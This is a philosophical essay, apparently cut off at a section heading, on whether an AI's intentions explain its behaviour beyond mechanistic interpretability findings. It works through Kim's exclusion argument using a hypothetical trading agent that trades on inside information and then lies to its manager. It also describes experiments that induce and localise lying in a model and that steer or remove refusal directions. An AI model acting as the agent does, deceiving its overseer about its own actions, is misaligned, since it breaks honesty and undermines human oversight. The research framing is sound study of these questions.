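# Intent-level explanations of AI models and what they add to mechanistic ones

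## Descriptions of intent and descriptions of mechanism

An intent-level explanation of an AI model's behaviour cites what the model aims at, believes or means to do, such as that a chatbot wanted to pass a test or meant to mislead a user. A mechanistic explanation cites the model's internal parts and how they interact to produce its output. Researchers can now give partial mechanistic explanations of some things that language models do, including some of their false statements. Philosophers have long asked whether a person's reasons still explain an action once neuroscience has described the brain processes behind it, and the same question now arises about a model's intentions and its internal computations.

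Most of the issues show up in one simple case. A firm runs a language model as a trading agent, which can place orders and reports to a manager. The firm forbids trading on inside information. A message reaches the agent with a tip about a merger that nobody has announced, and the agent buys shares in the company that is up for sale. The manager then asks whether it knew about the merger before it bought. The agent answers "No" and adds that it relied on public data. (The case simplifies published experiments with simulated trading agents.)

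An agent is a better test case for deceptive intent than a chatbot. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that the most convincing evidence of such intent comes from catching someone in actions that contradict what they assert, and that a model that only converses takes hardly any actions apart from its assertions. The trading agent both acts and makes assertions, so the record of its purchase can contradict its answer. The paper also warns that observers can't start from safe guesses about a language model's drives, as they can with an animal's drives to feed and flee, because researchers disagree about which drives a model has, or whether it has any.

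The obvious explanation of the denial is that the agent meant to hide the trade. This means roughly that the agent knew the purchase broke the rule, expected the manager to object, wanted to avoid that, and gave an answer that would keep the manager from finding out. The explanation is short, and we can use it to predict what the agent would do in other situations. If the manager had begun by reading the tip aloud, a flat denial would have been pointless, so we would expect a different answer. If the agent had bought on public data alone, it would have had nothing to hide.

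The mechanistic explanation takes more preparation.

### From the manager's question to the word "No"

A language model works on tokens, which are short strings of characters, often a word or part of one. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces each piece with a number. The trading agent's entire input, from the firm's rules to the manager's question, reaches the model as one long sequence of such numbers. The model's weights are billions of other numbers, which training adjusts and which stay fixed while the model runs. A forward pass runs the token sequence through those weights once and produces a probability for every possible next token.

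In the forward pass, each token becomes a vector (a list of numbers), and the vectors move through a stack of layers. The attention heads in a layer move information between positions in the text, so the vector for "bat" may lose its animal-related parts if "baseball" came earlier. A feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each position separately. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the result as a sum, which in simplified form is x′ = x + a + m, where x is the vector that enters the layer, a is what the attention heads add, m is what the feed-forward block adds, and x′ is what the next layer receives. Because each layer adds to what it receives, researchers can split the final scores into contributions from individual parts. The lists of numbers that the layers compute, called activations, change with every input, while the weights stay the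 same.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) explains that the token history fixes the model's state, which in turn fixes the scores of the possible next tokens. A separate procedure then selects one token, either by taking the highest score or by drawing at random. The selected token joins the history and the cycle repeats. A mechanistic explanation of the denial therefore has a fairly definite task, which is to explain why "No" scored higher than "Yes" at one point in the text. But if the selection was random, "No" may have been selected even though "Yes" scored higher, in which case the network's state does not favour the denial.

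Researchers usually describe activations in terms of features rather than individual numbers. Features are patterns in the activations, often directions, that researchers take to stand for one property, such as positive sentiment. Networks represent more features in a layer than it has neurons, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. To separate the features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. A circuit is a small part of the network, including its connections, that carries out a particular behaviour.

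With some of the tools, researchers can only observe a model. A probe, for example, is a small classifier trained to read a property off the model's activations. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare probing to decoding a word from the ripples its block letters make when thrown into a pond. The ripples carry the information, but the pond doesn't use it. Similarly, a successful probe doesn't show whether the model uses the decoded information.

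Other tools change the activations and record what happens. Ablation switches a component off, for instance by setting its output to zero. Steering adds a vector to the activations to change behaviour. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) lists refusal, sentiment and truth among the properties for which researchers have found usable directions. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. In Millière and Buckner's example, a researcher runs a model on "The capital of France is" and stores its activations, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is" and replaces one component's activation with the stored one. If "Paris" becomes more likely, that component carries information that matters to the answer.

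### A mechanistic account of the denial

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, used tools of this kind on a simpler falsehood. They told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to lie about facts such as the capital of Australia. A chat model's input has a few fixed formatting tokens between the question and the answer, and the computation behind the lies happened largely at those tokens. The intermediate layers there already favoured wrong answers such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne". When the researchers zeroed the feed-forward blocks at those positions in roughly the first fifteen layers, the model often answered truthfully again. Attention brought the subject of the question to the formatting tokens around layer 10 and the instruction to lie around layers 11 and 12, and the last position before the answer took up the combined result around layer 13. Truthful answers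 did not depend on the formatting tokens in the same way.

The mechanism was also sparse. On questions that the model normally got right but almost always lied about when told to, Huan and colleagues reduced false answers to the rate of its ordinary mistakes by zeroing 12 of its 1,024 attention heads. These ablations show which heads lying depends on. *Representations in Motion* (2026) describes the opposite test, which shows which heads can push an honest run towards a lie. It takes average activations from runs in which a system prompt told the model to lie, patches them into honest runs one component at a time, and measures how far the scores of "True" and "False" move.

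A mechanistic explanation of the trading agent's denial would have the same form. In a stylised version, attention heads in the middle layers copy information about the tip, the purchase and the rule to the positions just before the answer. Feed-forward blocks combine it, and the result raises the score of "No" above that of "Yes". Switching off those heads changes the answer to "Yes". This account doesn't refer to wanting, hiding or what the manager believes. The case only partly resembles the laboratory one, because the prompt for Huan and colleagues' model included an instruction to lie and the trading agent's did not. To give a real account, researchers would have to find out what, if anything, plays the part of that instruction.

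### What counts as mechanistic

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations of neural networks that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A model-level explanation covers only the network, not the software around it, such as the procedure that selects tokens or the tools that place orders. An ontic explanation cites things that really exist in the network rather than convenient idealisations. A causal-mechanistic explanation describes every step from cause to effect. An explanation is falsifiable if an experiment could show it to be wrong.

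Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast causal-mechanistic explanations with telic ones, which explain a thing by its purpose, as when someone says that the heart is there to pump blood. "It meant to hide the trade" looks telic, and if it is, it falls outside the definition. But the definition marks off a field of research, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not suggest that explanations outside the field are useless. The explanation also may not be telic. An intention to hide a trade, if the agent has one, could be a state that precedes the denial and helps cause it, whereas the purpose of a heart is not a state that the heart is in just before it beats. Explaining the denial by such a state would be a causal explanation, though not yet a step-by-step one.

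The model-level condition causes a different difficulty. Strictly, the trading agent is a system that contains a model, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that only systems act in the world. The network computes probabilities, and the purchase happened because the surrounding software selected tokens and sent an order to an exchange. An intent-level explanation is usually about the whole agent, while a mechanistic one is about the network. This difference is small for a one-word denial, but it would be larger for a plan that the agent carried out over several days using stored notes.

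Some people use "mechanistic" more loosely. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses of the word. The narrow technical sense covers work that finds causal mechanisms among a network's intermediate representations, and the broad technical sense covers any study of the network's internals. There are also two cultural senses, one referring to research from a particular community and the other to interpretability research in general. Some researchers want an even narrower technical sense, which would require a complete causal path from input to output.

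The difference between the broad and narrow technical senses of "mechanistic" matters for claims about deception. A probe that picks out false statements from activations is mechanistic in the broad sense but doesn't explain how the statements arise. Huan and colleagues' ablations meet the narrow standard, though they probably don't show the complete path from the question to the lie, since a dozen heads are only part of it. A mechanistic explanation in the narrow sense is a serious rival to an intent-level one because both concern what produced the lie.

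### Grain and Marr's levels

Mechanistic descriptions differ in grain, or how many distinctions they draw. At the finest grain, an account of the agent's "No" lists every activation in the forward pass. A coarser account names a few heads and features and leaves out the exact numbers. An algorithm is coarser still: if the history contains a purchase that broke a rule, and the question is about that purchase, raise the score of "No". Many lists of activations fit the same account of heads and features, and many arrangements of heads and features would carry out the same algorithm.

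The most detailed description of a model is not necessarily the best one. Millière and Buckner note that one could write a whole language model as a single enormous mathematical function, but this alone would explain nothing about why it behaves as it does in a given context. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) go further in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, arguing that no single level is the truly mechanistic one because mechanisms contain other mechanisms. One explanation may treat a neuron's firing as a simple step, while another explains the firing itself in terms of ion channels. Williams and colleagues see the same pattern in sparse autoencoders, which yield more or fewer features depending on the researcher's settings.

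The usual way to classify explanations by level of detail comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who in 1982 distinguished three levels at which one can study an information-processing system. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and why it solves that one. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and procedures it uses, and the implementation level concerns their physical realisation. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a purely computational explanation. When researchers asked GPT-4 to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and only 17% of the time if the answer was 29. The paper explains this gap without mentioning any component of the model. Training had optimised GPT-4 to predict text, and 30 is more common in text than 29.

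Researchers disagree about where mechanistic interpretability belongs among Marr's levels. Ku and colleagues put circuits and activation patching at the implementation level. Millière and Buckner put mechanistic interpretability at the algorithmic level, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve the implementation level for matrix multiplication and the hardware that performs it. Intent is even harder to place. It seems closest to the computational level, since both concern goals. But the goal in Ku and colleagues' example is predicting text, which training imposed on the model as a whole, while an intent can be as specific as hiding a particular trade from a particular manager. Marr's levels help sort mechanistic descriptions, but they do not show that intent belongs at the computational level.

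### Explaining by saying what would have been different

Judging whether intent adds to an explanation requires an account of what explanations do. The interventionist account suits neural networks well, because researchers can change any part of a network at will. On this account, as Woodward (1997) put it, to explain something is to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Hitchcock and Woodward give the example of a plant whose height Y depends on the water X₁ and fertilizer X₂ it receives: Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U, where U stands for unknown sources of error. The formula is far from a law of nature, but it explains the plant's height if it correctly gives how much the height would change with more water or less fertilizer.

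The same idea supplies a test for causes. C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. The intervention must set C from outside and can affect E only through C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* shows how the test excludes irrelevant factors. Birth control pills do not explain why a man who takes them does not become pregnant, because he would not become pregnant without them either. Causal generalisations also differ in the range of interventions under which they hold. The formula for the pull of a spring, for example, fails once the spring is stretched too far. A generalisation that holds under a wider range of interventions can be used to answer more questions.

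Both explanations of the denial can take this form. The mechanistic one implies that the agent would have answered "Yes" if certain heads had been off, and the intent-level one implies that it would have done so if it had not meant to hide the trade. Rescorla (2018) defends this reading for scientific psychology in *An interventionist approach to psychological explanation*. On his view, psychology explains behaviour by specifying how it would have differed if an intervention had altered the relevant psychological states. For the trading agent, the intent-level claim is harder to test in practice. A researcher can set a head's output to zero directly, but can reach an intent only by changing the prompt, the weights or the activations, and then needs further argument to show that the change altered the intent and not just the answer.

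### Three questions about the agent's intent

Disputes about whether "it meant to hide the trade" is a good explanation often run together three questions that need different evidence.

An agent's output does not settle whether it has the intent attributed to it. Shkolnikov imagines a device that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time the device trades and denies it, but nothing in the device selected the denial for its effect on anyone. Williams and colleagues report the standard philosophical view that deceiving means intentionally causing a false belief, and that lying requires disbelieving what one asserts. Whether language models have intentions and beliefs of the required kind is highly controversial, and part of the dispute is over what having them would involve. On one well-known view, the intentional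 stance, a system has them, roughly, if treating it as a rational agent predicts its behavior well.

The trading agent could intend to hide the purchase without that intent causing its denial. Suppose training has also left it with a strong tendency to answer "No" to any question about wrongdoing. Then it might have said "No" whatever it intended. An experiment could in principle detect this. A more general doubt comes from the exclusion argument, according to which a distinct intent never causes behavior that a mechanism is sufficient to produce.

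Even if a model's intent is a genuine cause of its behavior, citing it might add nothing to an explanation that already cites the mechanism. Franklin-Hall (2016) argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* that the interventionist account easily shows that high-level causes are relevant, but in its basic form does not show that high-level explanations are better. The account may even imply the opposite. If explanations are good because they answer questions about what would have been different, the most detailed explanation should answer the most questions and always be the best. Woodward has replied to this objection, and philosophers of science still disagree about whether leaving out detail can improve an explanation or only shorten it.

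These questions can have different answers. Talk of intent might help predict an agent that has no intents, much as people say that a thermostat wants the room warmer. By the ontic standard, such talk would be useful but would not explain anything. Evidence also tends to bear on one question more than on the others. A probe that separates honest from dishonest answers is at most evidence that some relevant state is present. An ablation shows that a component matters, but identifying that component with an intent takes a further step. Neither result bears directly on whether the word "intent" improves the explanation.

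### Coarse descriptions that are not mental

The last of these questions makes it easy to confuse two differences between "It meant to hide the trade" and a list of activations. The sentence is much coarser, and it is mental, in that it describes the agent by an aim. A description can have one of these properties without the other.

Refusal is a good example. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, collected eleven sets of prompts that models should decline or tend to decline, for reasons ranging from dangerous content to missing information. For each set they computed a refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on those prompts and on harmless ones. The directions differed considerably, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that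 they are at right angles. Yet steering along any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of refusal, from citing a policy to asking for clarification.

For someone who wants to predict whether a steered model will refuse, knowing that a refusal direction is active is about as informative as knowing which one. The first description is coarser, since it groups together internal states that the second would separate, but it doesn't attribute a mental state to the model. Joad and colleagues used an automatic classifier to decide which responses were refusals, and nothing in their method depends on the model being unwilling to do anything. Someone who wants to stop refusals, however, does need to know which direction is active. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for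 safety refusals, the model still refused roughly 30 to 50% of the requests that it should decline for other reasons.

A mental description can be fine-grained. "It meant to keep the manager from learning of the tip until after Friday's audit" draws distinctions that "a denial direction is active" does not. An argument for coarse explanations is therefore not yet an argument for intent-level ones. If a list of activations contains too much detail, "a denial direction is active" removes that detail as well as "it meant to hide the trade" does, so a defender of intent has to identify something that only the second description offers.

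## The argument that mechanism leaves intent no work to do

Jaegwon Kim, a philosopher of mind, argued that a mental state has no effects of its own if it is distinct from the physical state beneath it, because the physical state is already enough to cause whatever follows. This would mean that the trading agent's intent to hide the purchase did not cause its denial, even if the intent was real. Saying "it meant to hide the trade" might still help predict the agent's behavior, but it would not name a cause of that behavior.

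### Kim's argument

The argument presupposes supervenience, which means that the physical facts fix the mental ones, so that nothing can change mentally without changing physically. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* compares this to a picture from a dot-matrix printer. The dots fix what the picture shows, and nobody can alter the picture without altering some of the dots. Bennett (2007), in *Exclusion Again*, sets out the rest of the problem as five claims that cannot all be true:

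1. Mental properties are distinct from physical properties.
2. Every physical event has a sufficient physical cause.
3. Mental events sometimes cause physical events, and sometimes do so because of their mental properties.
4. The effects of mental causes are not systematically overdetermined, as a death is when two members of a firing squad each fire a fatal shot.
5. An effect has more than one sufficient cause only if it is overdetermined.

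A sufficient cause guarantees its effect, given the background conditions. The second claim is the closure of the physical, and the fifth is Kim's exclusion principle. Closure in this form allows physical events to have mental causes as well as physical ones. A stronger version, on which physical events have only physical causes, would settle the matter at the outset, and Bennett advises against starting from it.

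Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, breaks Kim's reasoning into steps that can be applied to the trading agent. Suppose the intent to hide the trade (M) causes a decision to deny knowing about the merger (M\*). M supervenes on some activations P in the middle layers, and M\* supervenes on activations P\* in later layers. P\* is enough to guarantee M\*, so Kim infers that M could cause M\* only by causing P\*. But P, together with the weights, is already sufficient for P\*. Since P\* is not overdetermined, the exclusion principle allows it only one sufficient cause, and by closure that cause is physical, so M has no causal role left.

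Kim resolved the conflict by giving up the first claim. If the intent is the activation pattern, there is one cause with two names, so there is no competition between causes. Most philosophers who accept closure have been unwilling to equate the intent with the activation pattern, and have looked for a fault in the exclusion principle instead.

### Closure in a neural network

The case for closure is much more direct for language models than for human beings, where it rests on conservation laws in physics and on the success of neuroscience in finding the brain processes behind behavior. Anyone with a model's weights and input can recompute every activation and next-token probability, and will find no gap that an intent would have to fill.

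The activations don't always guarantee the answer "No", because the token may depend on a random draw. Bennett notes that the exclusion problem remains under a weaker form of closure, on which physical antecedents fix only the probability of each physical event. A language model fits this weaker form almost by design. The network fixes the probability of "No", and the sampling procedure, which is equally free of intent, selects the token.

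But closure holds here only for the complete set of weights and activations, not for the features and circuits that researchers cite to explain a model's behavior. Huan and colleagues' dozen attention heads, for example, are not a sufficient cause of a lie. For the complete set, the rival to intent in Kim's argument is billions of arithmetic operations, which nobody would offer as an explanation of the denial.

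### Excluding causes and excluding explanations

Kim also defended explanatory exclusion, the principle that an event can have at most one complete and independent explanation. He did not always distinguish it from the causal principle. *Kim on Causal Exclusion* quotes passages from 1989 and 1991 in which Kim wrote of a single problem of "causal-explanatory exclusion".

The two principles have different consequences for the trading agent. The explanatory one forbids a second explanation only if it is independent of the first. If the agent's intent supervenes on its activations, the intent-level explanation depends on the mechanistic one, so both can stand. The causal principle, however, is meant to rule out this kind of dependent cause. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether Kim can hold both principles, since it is unclear why dependent explanations should be acceptable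 if dependent causes are not. Weslake (2024), in *Exclusion Excluded*, states the problem with a stricter principle, on which a complete causal explanation in terms of one set of properties rules out any causal explanation in terms of others. That version would forbid the intent-level explanation, but it is harder to believe.

Kim held that explanations track objective relations such as causation, and that two explanations that report the same causal relation are really one. Critics reply that this view counts too many statements as explanations. "The earthquake caused the collapse" explains why a building fell, but "The event that caused the collapse caused the collapse" does not, although both sentences pick out the same cause and effect. If the critics are right, how we describe a cause affects whether we have explained anything. Then even if Kim's reductionism were correct and the agent's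 intent were identical to an activation pattern, it would remain an open question whether the word "intent" improves the explanation.

### How secure the other premises are

The usual argument that mental properties are distinct from physical ones is multiple realization. Humans and sharks can both be hungry, though different neural activity realizes the hunger in each, so hunger can't be identical to either kind of activity. Similarly, two models with different weights might both intend to mislead a user. Kim replied by splitting the mental property into hunger-in-humans and hunger-in-sharks, each identical to its own physical state, with "hunger" as a label for both. He compared "Pains cause anxiety reactions" to "Jade is green". Jade is two different minerals, and Kim thought the sentence about pain might be no more unified as a scientific law than the one about jade. On this view, intents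 could still be causes within one model, but a generalization about what deceptive models do would group unrelated states under one word. Whether the states are unrelated is partly an empirical question, and the answer for two checkpoints of one model could differ from the answer for two models with different architectures.

One could also give up the third claim and accept that intents cause nothing. Donald Davidson gave the best-known reason not to. A student may want both to impress the teacher and to know the answer to a question, but ask it only out of a desire to know the answer. The natural way to say which desire the student acted on is to say which one caused the question. If intents cause nothing, it is hard to say how an agent that denied the trade in order to hide it differs from one that had the same intent but answered out of habit.

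One argument for the exclusion principle is that two sufficient causes of one effect are a rare coincidence, as when lightning strikes a barn just as someone drops a match in it. It would be incredible if every human action involved such a coincidence. But unlike the lightning and the match, an intent and the activations that realize it are not independent, so it is no coincidence that they occur together. Another argument is parsimony. If the physical cause is enough, we shouldn't add a second one. This is a reason not to add a new entity, but it is less clearly a reason not to count an entity already present as a cause.

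Kim's most intuitive argument depends on thinking of causes as things that produce their effects. If the physical cause supplies all of the push, then a mental cause would either push too far or not push at all. In a network, the contributions of individual heads and feed-forward blocks literally add up to the score of "No", with nothing left over for an intent, which makes this picture tempting. But an intent that consists in some of those contributions would not be a further item in the sum. A table with a 6 kg top and a 4 kg pedestal weighs 10 kg, and counting the table as well as its parts doesn't make it 20 kg. Block argues more generally that if causal laws at several levels each specify sufficient causes, we can't add up the work done at different levels. Interventionists reject the production picture altogether. Bennett thinks that the exclusion problem doesn't depend on any particular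 account of causation, so she looks for the fault elsewhere.

### The drainage objection

Block's main objection is that Kim's argument would rule out more than mental causation. Mental properties supervene on neurological ones, which supervene on biochemical ones, which supervene on the properties of atoms and particles. If sufficient causes at one level exclude causes at the level above, only fundamental physical properties can cause anything. Physicists have not settled whether there is a fundamental level, and if there is none, the argument implies that nothing causes anything. Block imagines a tobacco company's lawyer arguing on these grounds that it is an open question whether cancer ever causes death. Since that is not an open question, Block concludes that the exclusion principle is false.

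The objection also applies, with few changes, to networks. Features and circuits are coarser than the arithmetic beneath them, and the arithmetic is coarser than the hardware, since different chips can run the same weights. So anyone who uses Kim's argument to dismiss the agent's intent in favor of its attention heads has to explain why the argument doesn't apply to the heads too.

Kim's first answer was that the argument applies only between properties of the same thing. Socrates' pain competes with his neural properties as a cause because Socrates has both, but neither competes with the properties of his individual cells. In a network, this might stop the argument from ruling out a circuit as a cause in favor of the individual operations inside it. It does not help a feature, because the feature and the exact activations are properties of the same list of numbers. Block adds that the biochemical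 and atomic properties of Socrates' whole brain are also properties of Socrates, so the argument still applies between his neural properties and these lower-level ones.

Kim's better answer was that some properties of a whole are identical to arrangements of its parts, as being water is identical to being made of H₂O. Whatever the arrangement causes, the water causes, so there is no second cause to exclude. Kim repeated this defense in later work, including his reply to Block, *Blocking Causal Drainage and Other Maintenance Chores with Mental Causation*. Block replies that many useful properties have more than one composition. Diamond is a crystal and glass is not, yet both are rigid, and conservation of angular momentum applies in the same way to a rigid body of either material. If Kim splits rigidity into diamond-rigidity and glass-rigidity, he loses the property that the law is about.

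A defender of Kim can use the identity answer to keep individual features as causes. Suppose a layer has three activations, and a feature is a direction in that layer whose strength is 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.7x₃. The activations (2, 4, 0) and (6, 0, 0) both give a strength of 3. The feature's having strength 3 is not identical to either set of activations, but it is plausibly identical to the activations' satisfying the condition that the formula equals 3. A defender of intent can give the same answer. If some condition on the activations, however complicated, holds exactly when the model intends to hide a trade, then the intent can be identical to the activations' satisfying that condition. Researchers can write down the condition for a feature but can't yet write one down for an intent, and perhaps no such condition exists. If none exists, that would be a good reason, unrelated to exclusion,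 to doubt that the model has the intent.

Kim's answer helps even less with coarser mechanistic descriptions. "A refusal direction is active" covers all of Joad and colleagues' directions, which are united by their effect. Kim treats concepts of that kind as labels for whichever lower-level state plays the role. So it seems that his answer separates structural descriptions from functional ones, and that many descriptions interpretability researchers care about are functional, as descriptions of intent are.

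### When two sufficient causes are too many

Rejecting the exclusion principle requires some account of when two sufficient causes do overdetermine an effect. Bennett begins with clear cases, such as a firing squad or two children whose rocks hit a window together. Her test, which The Brains Blog's *Bennett on Non-Reductive Physicalism* states in plain words, uses two counterfactuals about a mental cause m, a physical cause p and an effect e:

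- If m had happened without p, e would still have happened.
- If p had happened without m, e would still have happened.

A mental cause m and a physical cause p overdetermine an effect e only if e would still have happened had m occurred without p, and also had p occurred without m. Both claims must be non-trivially true, as they are for a firing squad in which either shot alone would have killed the victim. Bennett argues that the second claim fails for mental causes. If p necessitates m, then p can't occur without m, so the claim is only trivially true. If p necessitates m only under certain surrounding conditions, then p could occur without m only if those conditions were missing, and p might then not cause e either. Dualists can't use this defense because they think the mental is something extra that the physical doesn't necessitate, and Bennett considers this the right result.

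Aimar (2011), in *Counterfactuals, Overdetermination and Mental Causation*, objects that the conditions that make a neural process a case of a particular thought need not be the conditions the process needs to cause its effect. Bill, who is afraid of dogs, sees a dog called Pong, thinks "that dog scares me", and closes his eyes. Another dog, Ping, is hidden behind Pong. Had Pong been absent, Bill would have seen Ping, had the same neural process, and closed his eyes. But he would have had a different thought, because it would have been about Ping. The neural process can therefore occur without the original thought and still have the same effect.

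This objection is stronger for language models than for people, because a model's only contact with the world is its input. Suppose researchers feed the trading agent's exact token history to a copy in a simulation where no shares were ever traded. The activations and the probability of "No" are the same. But on a view that ties thoughts to the things they are about, the copy can't intend to hide *that* purchase, because there was no purchase. Bennett's second counterfactual, or at least its probabilistic version, is then true. If the intent could also have led to "No" through somewhat different activations, the first is true as well, and her test no longer shows that it is harmless for the denial to have two causes.

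*Overdetermination and Causal Connections* offers a better test. It begins with cases where two closely related causes still seem to overdetermine an effect. In one, a sniper has orders to shoot on seeing a scarlet flag, and a second sniper has orders to shoot on seeing a red one. Someone waves a scarlet flag, and both bullets hit the victim at once. Nothing can be scarlet without being red, but the death is no less overdetermined for that. According to the paper, this is because the flag's being scarlet and its being red lead to the death by independent routes. There is no overdetermination when the causes have no independent causal connections to the effect.

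The trading agent's denial passes this test. The only route from the state of the middle layers to the word "No" is the rest of the forward pass, and nobody who attributes an intent to the agent supposes that the intent reaches the output by another route. But passing shows only that the intent could be a cause without raising the exclusion problem. A wound may depend on the knife's shadow, in that there would have been no wound without the shadow, but the shadow did not cause the wound. Bennett accepts this limit, and says that answering the exclusion problem doesn't require a positive account of how the mental causes things. One such account is the subset view, on which the intent has some of its realizer's causal powers, but in *Emergence, Exclusion, and the Proper Subset of Powers Strategy* (2024) she argues that the view's advantages come with greater drawbacks than they seem to.

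### Experiments on the intuitions behind exclusion

Kim claimed that the exclusion problem arises from "a perfectly intuitive and ordinary understanding of the causal relation". Blanchard, Murray and Lombrozo (2022), in *Experiments on causal exclusion*, tested this claim on people recruited online in the United States. They used invented plants and rocks instead of minds, because some participants might not think that minds are physical. In the main story, lizards that eat a plant called a yorgi get small tears in their arteries. Some participants read that all yorgis consist of the same molecules. Others read that there are two kinds of yorgi, whose molecules damage arteries in different ways. If people share Kim's view, the second group should be more inclined than the first to credit the molecules and deny that being a yorgi matters.

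In the first experiment, 68 participants had to choose whether a particular yorgi caused arteritis because it was a yorgi or because of its molecules. Among the 52 who agreed that a yorgi is nothing more than its molecules, those who read about one kind of molecule strongly preferred the molecular answer, while those who read about two kinds showed no clear preference. Kim's view predicts a difference in the opposite direction.

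The second experiment had 322 participants and also let them answer that both explanations were true. Blanchard and colleagues varied the wording because some philosophers think exclusion is plausible only for causes that physically produce their effects. Asking about physical production should therefore have suited Kim's view best. Among those who accepted that yorgis are nothing more than molecules and had read about two kinds, 55% chose "both" when asked what made a difference, 70% when asked what caused the arteritis, and 77% when asked what physically produced it. Only 10 to 23% said that the molecules alone were responsible.

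In the third experiment, with 218 participants, people did exclude the coarser cause in one case. One kind of yorgi caused arteritis by stretching the arteries and the other by making tiny holes in them. When Blanchard and colleagues asked what caused the arteritis, most participants again said "both" (52 to 65%, depending on the wording). But when asked what caused the tiny holes, 64 to 71% said only the molecules did. In the version with a single kind of yorgi, 10 to 19% gave that answer.

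These results don't show that the exclusion principle is false, but they remove one of Kim's reasons for it. The third experiment also suggests that people accept a coarse cause for a coarse effect but want a finer cause when the effect is more specific. If this carries over to the trading agent, people might accept that an intent caused it to deny the trade, but not that the intent caused "No" to have a probability of 0.83 rather than 0.82. This is a guess, since nobody has run the experiment with intents or with AI models.

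### "It is only matrix multiplication"

Popular arguments against attributing mental states to language models are similar in structure to Kim's. Their proponents argue that a model is only multiplying matrices, or only predicting the next token, so there is no need to suppose that it believes or intends anything. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) call these superfluity arguments in *Deflating Deflationism*. They hold that such an argument succeeds only if accepting the non-mental explanation requires rejecting the mental one (Competition) and the non-mental explanation is the better of the two (Better Explanation).

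Grzankowski and colleagues ask why matrix multiplication should rule out beliefs when the firing of neurons does not. Anyone who uses the argument must either apply it to humans as well or say what makes models different. Pointing out that a model predicts the next token does not rule out beliefs either, because next-token prediction covers many tasks. To predict the last word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a model may have to reason. To continue a story about a trader who lies to a manager, it may have to keep track of what the manager knows. Grzankowski and colleagues do accept that some explanations compete. If a model says that it is in pain, its training on many human descriptions of pain may fully explain the report and leave no reason to suppose that the model feels pain.

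On Better Explanation, they concede that the non-mental account is more parsimonious, but parsimony decides between explanations only when other things are equal. "It is multiplying matrices" is true whatever a model outputs, and would have been just as true if the trading agent had answered "Yes". Such accounts, they write, "retrospectively explain everything while predicting nothing". A mental explanation makes predictions that could be wrong. If a model passes a test of whether it can track another person's false belief, and we explain this by saying that it has a theory of mind, we predict that it will pass other tests of the same ability.

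This reply works against the slogans, but not against a detailed circuit-level account. Huan and colleagues' claim about which heads lying depends on could have been refuted when they switched those heads off. An account that names the heads behind the trading agent's denial would be just as open to refutation, and would predict the effects of changes inside the network that the intent-level explanation doesn't cover. Both explanations are then informative, but they are good at different things. We can readily use the intent-level one to predict what will happen if the manager reads the tip aloud first. We might be able to predict this from the circuit-level one too, but only if researchers have worked out what the circuit does with inputs of that kind.

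A detailed account can also meet the Competition condition in a way that the slogans can't. Suppose the circuit behind the denial raises the score of "No" in response to any question about wrongdoing, and takes no input from the part of the history that records the purchase. Then the denial did not come from an intent to hide that purchase, and the intent-level explanation is wrong. If the circuit instead combines the purchase, the rule and what the manager has been told, an account of it looks more like a description of how the intent works. Both accounts are mechanistic, so finding a mechanism is not enough to debunk the intent. It depends on which mechanism researchers find.

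### Arguments from a model's history

Grzankowski and colleagues also discuss what they call exclusion arguments, which differ from Kim's. Kim's argument grants that a mental state is present but denies that it does anything, whereas these arguments deny that a model could have the mental state at all, because its history or makeup is the wrong kind. Their main example comes from Emily Bender and colleagues, who argued in 2021 that text from a language model is not "grounded in communicative intent", since the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. A system trained to predict words can produce coherent text, as can someone who grew up among speakers and had to work out what they meant, but on this view only the second history gives rise to understanding.

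Hilary Putnam's example of an ant shows why this argument is serious. An ant crawling across sand happens to trace a line that looks like Winston Churchill. It has never seen Churchill and did not mean to draw him, so we don't say that it has depicted him, however good the likeness. The trading agent's "No" might likewise resemble a lie without being one. The replies to the superfluity arguments don't answer this objection. The comparison with human brains doesn't support the case for models, because people do have the right kind of history, and the fact that an attribution helps predict a model's behavior doesn't show that the model has that kind of history too.

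Grzankowski and colleagues reply that it is far from obvious that models lack what Bender and colleagues require. A model might learn to represent people's states of mind while learning to predict what they write. This is especially plausible when developers later train it with human feedback, because the reward then comes from a second model that estimates what people prefer. They also point out that cognitive science has not settled which histories are necessary for which mental states. Both points are fair, but the first does not show that models have intentions, because a model could represent what a listener thinks without intending to change it.

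If history does matter, two networks could have identical weights and activations, one produced by training and the other assembled by chance, and only the first might intend anything. Intent would then depend on a network's past as well as its weights and activations, and no probe or ablation could tell the two networks apart.

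## Intent as a determinable, and the subset view of causal powers

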